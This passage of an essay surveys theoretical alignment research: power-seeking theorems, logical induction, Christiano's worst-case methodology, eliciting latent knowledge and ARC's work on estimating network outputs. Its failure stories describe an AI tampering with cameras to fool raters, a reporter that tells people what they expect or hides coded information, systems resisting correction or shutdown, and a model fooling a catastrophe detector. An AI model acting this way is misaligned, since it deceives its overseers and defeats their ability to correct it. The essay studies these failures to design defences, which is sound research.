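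In 2019 Turner tried to explain this for arbitrary computable environments and got stuck. This time he made progress by specializing. He drew environments with a few states and fixed moves between them. In one of them, it seemed to him that most agents would go from state 1 to state 3, and he asked himself why. He then remembered a paper he had read for his qualifying exam, which described such environments by the paths through the future open to an agent instead of by the agent's rules for choosing actions.

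A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose an agent in state 1 can move to state 2 and stay there forever, or move to state 3 and then to state 4 or 5 and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up. For any goal that ranks state 2 highest, swapping the values of states 2 and 4 gives a goal that ranks state 4 highest, and swapping those of 2 and 5 gives one that ranks state 5 highest. Moving to state 3 is best under both new goals so, ties aside, it is best under twice as many goals as moving to state 2. If state 2 means being switched off, staying on is best under most goals.

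*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) develops this argument for finite environments. Its proofs use actions whose possible futures contain a copy of the futures available after another action, as states 4 and 5 each copy state 2 here. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond finite environments and perfect decisions. It covers many ways of making decisions that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner learned what to prove from the small cases before he reached the general theorem. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents his work on side effects and power together.

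These theorems concern how many goals favour staying on, and don't establish which goals a trained system will have. If training rarely produces such goals, it doesn't matter how many there are. Turner himself later worried that readers would take the results about optimal policies as forecasts of what training produces.

### Putting a price on unproved statements

Logical induction is a more ambitious case of solving a problem without practical limits. It concerns uncertainty that no observation can remove. If we don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it's only because we haven't calculated it. An AI is often in this position when it reasons about what a program will do or about its own future conclusions.

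Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and we should be as sure of the digit as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every theorem, so anyone who follows the rules perfectly must already know them all.

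Researchers had proposed many properties that a better method should have. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) listed 17 and designed their method to meet two: a computer must be able to carry it out, and no efficient betting scheme should reliably make money from it. Ten of the other properties turned out to follow from these two.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. Programs called traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. On day n, each trader has time polynomial in n to choose its strategy.

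Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes a proof, each new share earns the trader 50 cents, so its profits grow without limit, although it risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which one is true.

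We define exploitation in general by valuing a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the proofs so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its losses stay within a fixed limit but its gains don't. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and they call any sequence of prices that meets this criterion a logical inductor.

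The criterion relaxes an older one. Philosophers have long defended probability theory by arguing that a rational person's odds shouldn't allow any bettor to guarantee a profit. But a bettor who knows a theorem that the person doesn't can guarantee a profit, so a rational person would have to know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bettors to polynomial time but let the reasoner take as long as it likes to set each day's prices.

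### How the algorithm works

Setting the prices looks circular, because the traders respond to them. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, every price leads to a trade. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

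For a single trader, we can find suitable prices with a rule that raises each statement's price by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, and keeps it between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can want to buy only shares that already cost $1 and to sell only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most $1 in total.

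The remaining step is to turn infinitely many traders into one:

1. List every polynomial-time trader. We can do this by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and making no trade on days when the program runs over its limit.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, scaling down its trades so that it can't lose more than the budget.
3. Combine the copies into one large trading firm, which holds a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of the k-th trader's copy with budget b. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
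4. Set each day's prices against this firm.

If some trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. The firm has a fixed share of that copy and loses at most $2 in total on all the others, so it would make unlimited gains too. But the prices are set so that the firm never makes more than $1. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

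Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every statement eventually settles, because if it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability, and the final price of every theorem is $1.

These properties concern the distant future, and a simple program could achieve the last of them by setting every price to $0 and raising it to $1 when a proof appears. The more impressive results are about recognizing patterns before the proofs appear. For example, a program might take an extremely long time to run but always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The statement that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write down, but the prover can confirm it only by running the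 program, perhaps centuries after day n. The price of the n-th statement on day n nevertheless approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep making a profit by buying these shares cheaply and waiting for the proofs.

When there is no pattern to find, the prices match the frequencies. Take the statement that the A(n, n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7, where A is the Ackermann function. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the statement's price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows.

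Self-reference causes logical inductors little trouble. Suppose that, for each day n, a statement is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. As n grows, these prices approach 80 cents, so closely that traders can't tell which side they will fall on. A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Conditional on later considering a statement more than 95% likely, it assigns the statement a probability of roughly 95% or higher. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust for agents that rely on proof alone.

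A logical inductor can stay uncertain about a general statement even when it settles every instance. It learns to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will find nothing. But if its prover works from Peano arithmetic, which can't prove its own consistency, the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1. Some limitation of this kind is unavoidable because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, no computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every general claim whose instances all check out.

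### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They describe its running time as abysmal, though it isn't well defined because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices.

A faster computer wouldn't remove every limitation. No algorithm can compute, for every statement and every threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day by which the statement's price must have passed that threshold if the statement is a theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. The price of a statement with no proof settles somewhere below $1, so we would eventually find either a proof or a price below a threshold it should have passed by then. This would decide provability in arithmetic, which no algorithm can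 do.

The guarantees also apply only to infinite sequences of statements, not to any single statement. If we replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor. So if someone wants to know the chance that a particular program will fail next week, none of these theorems guarantees that the algorithm's answer will be accurate. They also can't direct the algorithm to focus on that question, because it has no way of choosing what to work on. Widening the problem from one statement to all statements made it solvable, since traders can exploit inconsistencies between statements, but the solution no longer answers the original question.

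In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions by replacing the traders with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Their agent keeps testing these hypotheses and follows the ones whose recommendations earn the promised rewards.

### Getting back to a real computer

*Unbounded analysis* concedes that errors are more likely to survive in a program that nobody can run. A more serious worry is that the solution may work only because it assumes there are no practical limits. Shannon's program can still play chess, though less well, if it looks six moves ahead instead of to the end of the game. Debate has been harder to adapt, and researchers have recovered its guarantee for limited debaters only on some questions.

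AIXI has also proved hard to scale down. Yudkowsky (2015) describes a variant that limits the length and running time of the hypotheses it considers. This makes the computation finite but still impractical, since even a short program length of 1,000 bits allows about 10³⁰¹ programs.

Defenders of the method reply that an unbounded solution gives practical programs something to approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues point to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI builds. No computer can carry it out, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity is now common in machine learning. They hope for something similar from logical induction, and suggest trying a few fast, simple traders in a narrow domain, with approximate prices. Solomonoff's theory shows that an impractical theory can resemble good practice, but not that the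 practice came from the theory or that engineers would have missed it otherwise. Chess is better evidence because later programs did search Shannon's tree, but people chose this example after it had worked.

Machine learning raises a different difficulty for the claim that we must understand a problem before we can solve it. Nobody can write down what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, yet trained networks recognize cats very well. The claim is still technically true, because the training procedure is itself a program that we could run on an unlimited computer. But this means engineers can have a working program and still be confused about the problem. For cats this hardly matters, since anyone can check the answers by looking at the photographs. To check whether a trained system has the goal its developers intended, they would need to know what to look for, and they can't learn that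 just by having unlimited computing power.

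## Requiring a method to work in the worst case

Whether a training method produces safe AI systems depends on facts that are hard to predict, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how both change as networks grow. Researchers could study these facts and design a method to suit them. In a 2021 post, *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano proposed looking for a method that works however the facts turn out.

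He most wanted to prevent "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to this. He also rejects it if the resulting systems couldn't compete with ones trained in the ordinary way, since developers would then have a reason not to use it.

This strengthens the original problem, because the method must cope with every way that training might plausibly turn out. Christiano called it a much higher bar and possibly an impossible task, but he gave three reasons why the research might be easier:

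- One failure story is enough to reject a method, and thinking of a story is often quicker than finding out how the method behaves in practice.
- Researchers can use simple or extreme toy cases, because a method that is supposed to work in every case has to work in those too.
- The method has a good chance of working on future systems even if nobody can forecast what they will be like.

The benefit of the worst-case requirement is clearest in toy cases, where a single failure is enough to show that a method doesn't meet it. If the method only had to work on typical networks, its inventor could dismiss the failure as unrealistic, and settling the matter might take an expensive experiment.

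Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible failure story. At best he expected convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, and some years of unsuccessful attempts to refute the method, followed by a much larger practical effort. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

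### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and telling a story about how it fails. His first example is training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

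In the failure story, the AI has a better model of the world than the raters do. One possible plan is to secretly take control of the cameras and feed them fake scenes, which can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared this to building a nice little village in front of the camera while everything outside the picture is terrible. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, but nothing he knew about the world ruled it out, so he rejected the algorithm.

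Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants. But the AI might rely on knowledge it absorbed from a huge amount of video, and the assistants might be unable to reconstruct that knowledge by splitting questions into parts.

Christiano's next proposal was imitative generalization. "Generalization" here refers to how learned behaviour carries over to new inputs. Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on them might learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and would then fail on huskies standing on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, and people find it far more believable.

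Imitative generalization uses this human judgement by searching for written instructions, z, that people could follow to label the photographs. It looks for the z that maximizes

log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people who accept them would give to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. Models trained to imitate these judgements do most of the scoring, since people couldn't score every candidate. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photographs. For harder tasks, z could be a neural network with notes on what each part does. The hope is that people could use everything the AI has learned, and so tell when a plan would hack the cameras.

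In Christiano's counterexample, the best model of the world describes it entirely in terms of atoms. The model includes a simple procedure for reading the camera's data off the simulated atoms, so it predicts the video very well. Adding a description of how atoms make up people and buildings would make the model longer and therefore less plausible, without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves this description out, and people can't use the model to answer the questions they care about.

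Christiano found that this story contradicted itself, since a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. The AI would have to use an approximation, but that approximation could still lack human concepts, and the same difficulty would arise. He concluded that the story could probably happen and went back to improving the algorithm.

If every algorithm fails, the next step is to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano counts this as a second kind of victory, because it would identify what any successful method has to assume about the world.

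### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats the difficulty behind these stories as a separate problem. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan (a sequence of actions) to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage looks best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the chosen plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

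To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and they hope that its honesty will carry over to the rest. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

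- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports where it is.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The two reporters give the same answers on the training data, because it includes only cases that people judge correctly. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator fits them better, since it reproduces people's mistakes. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding a training method that produces an honest reporter using few more resources than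 training the predictor alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested proposals on a toy case in which both people and the predictor reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They admitted that real networks are messier, but saw no reason why this would make honesty easier.

Some proposals try to produce training data that the human simulator would get wrong. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then record what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, an observer may not think to check for that one. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred would fit this data and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

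AI assistants could teach people more physics. The counterexample is that training, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge with much less compute than anything resembling science. A system that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. Imitative generalization avoids this problem by searching directly for the best model that people could use, but that model may not contain anything corresponding to "diamond".

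Other proposals allow both reporters to fit the data but add a penalty meant to be larger for the human simulator. The developers could penalize complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This fails if the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that translating it is even more complex. Penalizing computation fails for a similar reason if human reasoning is fairly easy to simulate, although Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of training data might make this penalty work.

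A third penalty applies when a reporter uses late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed whether the diamond is stolen, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished footage. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could then finish before an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

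Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to propose training strategies, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for each winning proposal. To win, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples published so far. *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The Center then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

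One winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalizing abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, in a series of robberies, the thief might put up a screen showing a false picture, faster each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine robberies, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The human simulator then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed, while the direct translator answers "stolen" every time. However, the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then be a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers would have to change abruptly too.

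The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers should help, but a dishonest reporter could also help by hiding information in its answers to questions that people can't check, for example by using claims about the far side of the moon as a code.

Several other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only small updates to remain honest. But a predictor might acquire a second, different way of making predictions. The reporter would then need a new translation, and simulating a person might be simpler than learning one.

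The contest drew nearly 200 attempts, and the Alignment Research Center's researchers could refute all of them on paper. That doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, because the center had already considered approaches like most of those submitted, and some of its counterexamples needed extra pessimistic assumptions.

### What cryptography and linear programming suggest

Theoretical computer scientists routinely look for worst cases, but their cases are usually exact, such as a particular network on which an algorithm runs slowly. A story about an AI can never be completely exact because it involves too much of the world. Christiano replies that cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and that these stories gradually became exact definitions.

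Suppose a general sends either "attack" or "retreat", encrypted with a public key, which lets anyone encrypt messages but not decrypt them. If the method always encrypts the same word in the same way, an enemy can read the message without the secret key by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches the one the general sent. Semantic security, one of the definitions Christiano mentions, rules this out. It requires that the encrypted message give no efficient eavesdropper any significant help in working out anything about the original except its length. To meet this definition, a public-key method must use randomness, so that encrypting the same word twice gives different results.

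Commenting on the post, Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, said that the comparison made him more pessimistic about alignment, and asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident in the definitions and proofs. Christiano thought that theorists could easily describe attacks that the security proofs of most practical systems don't cover, and that people leave these gaps open mainly because they don't care enough about security. His view supports the method of telling attack stories, but it isn't reassuring about how a company racing its competitors would use them.

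Linear programming shows how the worst case can mislead. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat sides, and the best solution, if there is one, is at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbour is better.

Victor Klee and George Minty found regions that make the simplex method very slow. As a small example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, y lies between 0.4x and 1 − 0.4x, and we want to make y as large as possible. The region has four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0.4), (1, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best corner, (0, 1), is one step from (0, 0), but y also rises at every step of the longer route through (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.6). We can add more variables by requiring each to lie between 0.4 times the one before and 1 minus that amount. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ corners and a route that visits all of them, improving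 at every step. Klee and Minty scaled their examples so that Dantzig's original rule for choosing the next corner follows this route. With 50 variables, it takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or about 36 years at a million steps a second.

These examples are fragile. With 50 variables, the first step of the long route improves the solution by only 0.4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. A random error of one part in a million in the constraints would overwhelm such a difference. This is why the slight random perturbations in Spielman and Teng's analysis make such a difference. If T(x) is the time the method takes on a linear program x, we can compare

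worst case: the maximum over x of T(x)
smoothed: the maximum over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, σ sets the size of the perturbation, and E is the average over g. An adversary may still choose x, but can't control the noise. With no noise the smoothed measure equals the worst case, and with a great deal it approaches an average case.

*Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) gives a bound on the simplex method's smoothed running time. For d variables and n constraints, it is proportional to

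d²√(log n)/σ² + d⁵(log n)^(3/2).

The bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero, as it must to be consistent with Klee and Minty's examples. The same kind of analysis explains the speed of several other algorithms with bad worst cases, including popular ones for grouping data and planning routes.

Rejecting every algorithm that has a counterexample would rule out the simplex method, and it might also rule out a good way of eliciting latent knowledge. The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. This fails in the toy case, but Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that it would work, and some researchers expect that it will.

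How far the comparison holds depends on where the bad cases come from. Unlike the people who write linear programs, the vault's AI is in effect searching for bad cases, because the plan that looks best may be the rare one that fools people. Small random errors won't protect against this search. But nobody deliberately chooses the worst way for a network to represent the world, so requiring a method to work for even the worst representation may be too strict. A smoothed analysis of training would need some idea of which networks training is likely to produce, and Christiano wanted a method that doesn't depend on knowing this.

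The consequences of failure also differ. Engineers could use the simplex method for decades before anyone explained its speed, because they could stop a slow run. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it.

### Disputes about the method

Christiano never defined "plausible", and much of the discussion under *My research methodology* was about what it means. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the approach but asked how to tell when a failure story is good enough to reject an algorithm. People had objected early on that iterated amplification would struggle with tasks such as translation when the people involved knew only one of the two languages, and Shah asked why Christiano had switched to a different algorithm only years later. Christiano answered that his standard was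 low, since he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. He thought every version of iterated amplification had a failure story, but until about 2017 he had hoped to fix the algorithm without too many big changes.

Shah then offered a story that applies to any algorithm. The designers overlook some situation, the model learns a rule that works in every situation they considered, and the rule fails disastrously when the overlooked one occurs. If this story counts against a method, every method fails. Christiano said that he starts from roughly this story but then has to explain what the rule is and why its failure leads the AI to kill people. He adds details until they contradict each other or he is convinced that someone could fill in the rest. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he has to decide when to stop adding details. Shah didn't dispute this,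 but said he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgement.

Two careful researchers might reach different verdicts on the same algorithm. The vault problem makes this less likely by counting only clear failures, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. Researchers can agree that the diamond is gone even if they define knowledge differently.

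Another objection is that the stories involve models unlike any real network, such as one that simulates physics or derives facts from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do some reasoning of these kinds, along with much else, and that he knew of no alignment method that works only because a network is complicated. A commenter worried instead that a method could succeed on every toy case and still fail in practice. Christiano answered that researchers were still far from a method that passes even the toy cases, and he suspected that a method that passed them would have the right basic shape.

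The task may also be impossible. Christiano admitted that he saw no reason to think a bridge could be built that would never fall down, even in the worst case. But he thought alignment was more like software security, where careful programming should be able to stop a malicious file from making a computer record its owner's keystrokes, whatever the facts about file compression turn out to be. One commenter objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a design that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it might be the default without countermeasures, but still thought it was avoidable.

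He also argued that theorists usually either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. But this impression came mostly from precisely stated problems, and he said the vagueness of alignment was a major reason to doubt that it would apply there.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact statement of the problem and a negative answer for methods in which an evaluator rewards an AI for answers the evaluator believes are correct. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. An honest AI and one that predicts the evaluator's opinion then earn the same rewards in training. If nothing else in the training method favors one capable AI over another, training may produce the one that predicts opinions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn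 to predict, every AI that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's opinion rather than answer honestly.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their result holds even without the mismatch between atoms and diamonds that made imitative generalization fail. But the result rules out only a guarantee. Training on correct answers might still produce an honest AI nearly every time, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. Nor does the theorem cover methods that choose between AIs by examining their internal computations. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that some information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, and the Alignment Research Center went on to study how to explain what a network is doing inside.

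## From explaining any network to matching random sampling

After its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center set out to explain why networks behave as they do. It posed the question for every computation, not just neural networks. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general framework for heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about how it arises but don't prove that the estimate is right.

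In a heuristic argument, one usually assumes that two things are independent until someone points out a connection. For example, a small circuit might output 1 when "x and y" and "y and z" are both true, where each input is true half the time. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so assuming independence gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8 because both parts use y. Pointing out the shared input corrects the estimate. The Center uses "explanation" to mean a fact like this, about a computation's structure, that improves predictions of its output.

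The no-coincidence principle, a name Christiano credits to Gowers, holds that if a heuristic argument makes some behaviour look extremely unlikely and it happens anyway, there must be a structural reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 essay from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a random reversible circuit, which shuffles the possible strings of N bits. The chance that it leaves every string where it was is about 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or about 1 in 10³⁵ for five bits. If we found a circuit that did this, we would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

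The principle is hard to refute. The Center accepts that heuristic arguments often fail and claims only that a more sophisticated argument would then account for the failure, so not having found that argument doesn't disprove the principle. For several years, the Center's researchers also had no standard for deciding when an estimation method was good enough.

### A more specific goal

In *Competing with sampling*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center described the conceptual and theoretical progress made in 2025 as the fastest since 2022, and attributed most of it to the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output better than random sampling does.

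This is one team's account of its own work, but it is evidence against generalizing for its own sake. The older question covered every computation but gave researchers no clear next step. The new goal covered an equally broad range of networks but had a definite standard of success, so researchers could pick a small problem, compare their method with sampling, and know whether they had solved it.

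The goal also has a practical use. Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They could search for the kinds of input that make a catastrophe most likely and train the model to make it less likely on those inputs. Both steps require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and if catastrophes are rare, sampling is extremely slow. (A clever model might also fool the detector. The Center hopes to flag outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason, but nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise conjecture.)

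Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million, and we know from studying the network that the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But we can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

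The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single unusual situation caused all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### What counts as mechanistic

The Center wants a mechanistic estimator, one that never assumes that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

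Suppose we test 1,000 of the 2³⁰ numbers at random, and 520 score +1 while the other 480 score −1, so the scores add up to 40. Sampling then gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might instead start from the heuristic argument that the scores behave like independent coin flips. If so, we can't use the scores we have seen to predict the rest, which we should still expect to average zero. The estimated average over all the numbers is then 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

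In this case the mechanistic estimate is much better. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the scores grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would for coin flips. Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. It was still unproved when the essay appeared in June, but the heuristic estimate was already good.

With a bad heuristic argument, the estimate could be far off. If every number had scored +1, the same estimator would have returned 1,000/2³⁰ instead of 1. The Center conjectures that in any such case, some short explanation would fix the estimate.

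### The matching sampling principle

In its first form, the conjecture concerns a program M with adjustable parameters θ, such as a neural network with its weights. For every such M there is a mechanistic estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

- G runs in time at most a constant multiple of Time(M)/ε², which is how long it takes to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
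- G's squared error is at most ε² · Var(M), which is the expected squared error from averaging the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs.

For example, if M outputs 0 and 1 equally often and ε is 0.01, G has roughly enough time to run M 10,000 times and must come within 0.005 of M's true average output.

This version is flawed because the explanation is allowed to depend on θ, so it can simply include the average output. G can then copy that value, and nobody would learn anything about the network.

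The Center repaired the flaw by asking for a whole family of answers. In the revised principle, M takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The explanation must be fixed before c is chosen at random, and G must then estimate the average over x for that particular c. The new bound on its error is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation of the permitted length.

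In the induction proofs, a stronger claim gave the solver a stronger assumption to use. Here the stronger requirement rules out a trivial solution, so a method that meets it is worth having. To avoid demanding too much, the Center requires G to be accurate on average over contexts, not for every context. A context c might encode an arbitrary program, and because the explanation doesn't depend on c, it couldn't help with the worst of these programs.

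One special case is as hard as the general problem. Let M be a universal machine that treats θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. Any other architecture and its parameters can be written as a program only slightly longer than the parameters. An estimator that worked for the universal machine would therefore work for all architectures with the same limit on their running time.

### Why sampling might be beatable

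Random samples are representative with high probability, so it isn't obvious that a method that doesn't rely on them can do as well. *Competing with sampling* considers a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the discrepancy.

If the discrepancy is too large to be chance, something must explain it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations itself.

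With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and count the rest as 0.5 each. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that of sampling with the same number of runs. This improvement is modest, which is why the principle is only that a method can match sampling. The Center expects a method that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

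One surprising consequence of the principle is that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

As stated, the principle also guarantees only that an explanation exists. A more useful version requires that, for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that follows the training and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computing power.

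### Following a distribution through a network

The Center's most developed results concern multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, a simple kind of neural network. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs are drawn independently from a standard bell curve.

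Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, passes numbers called cumulants through the network instead of individual inputs. Together, the cumulants summarize the whole distribution. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. Second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how two neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

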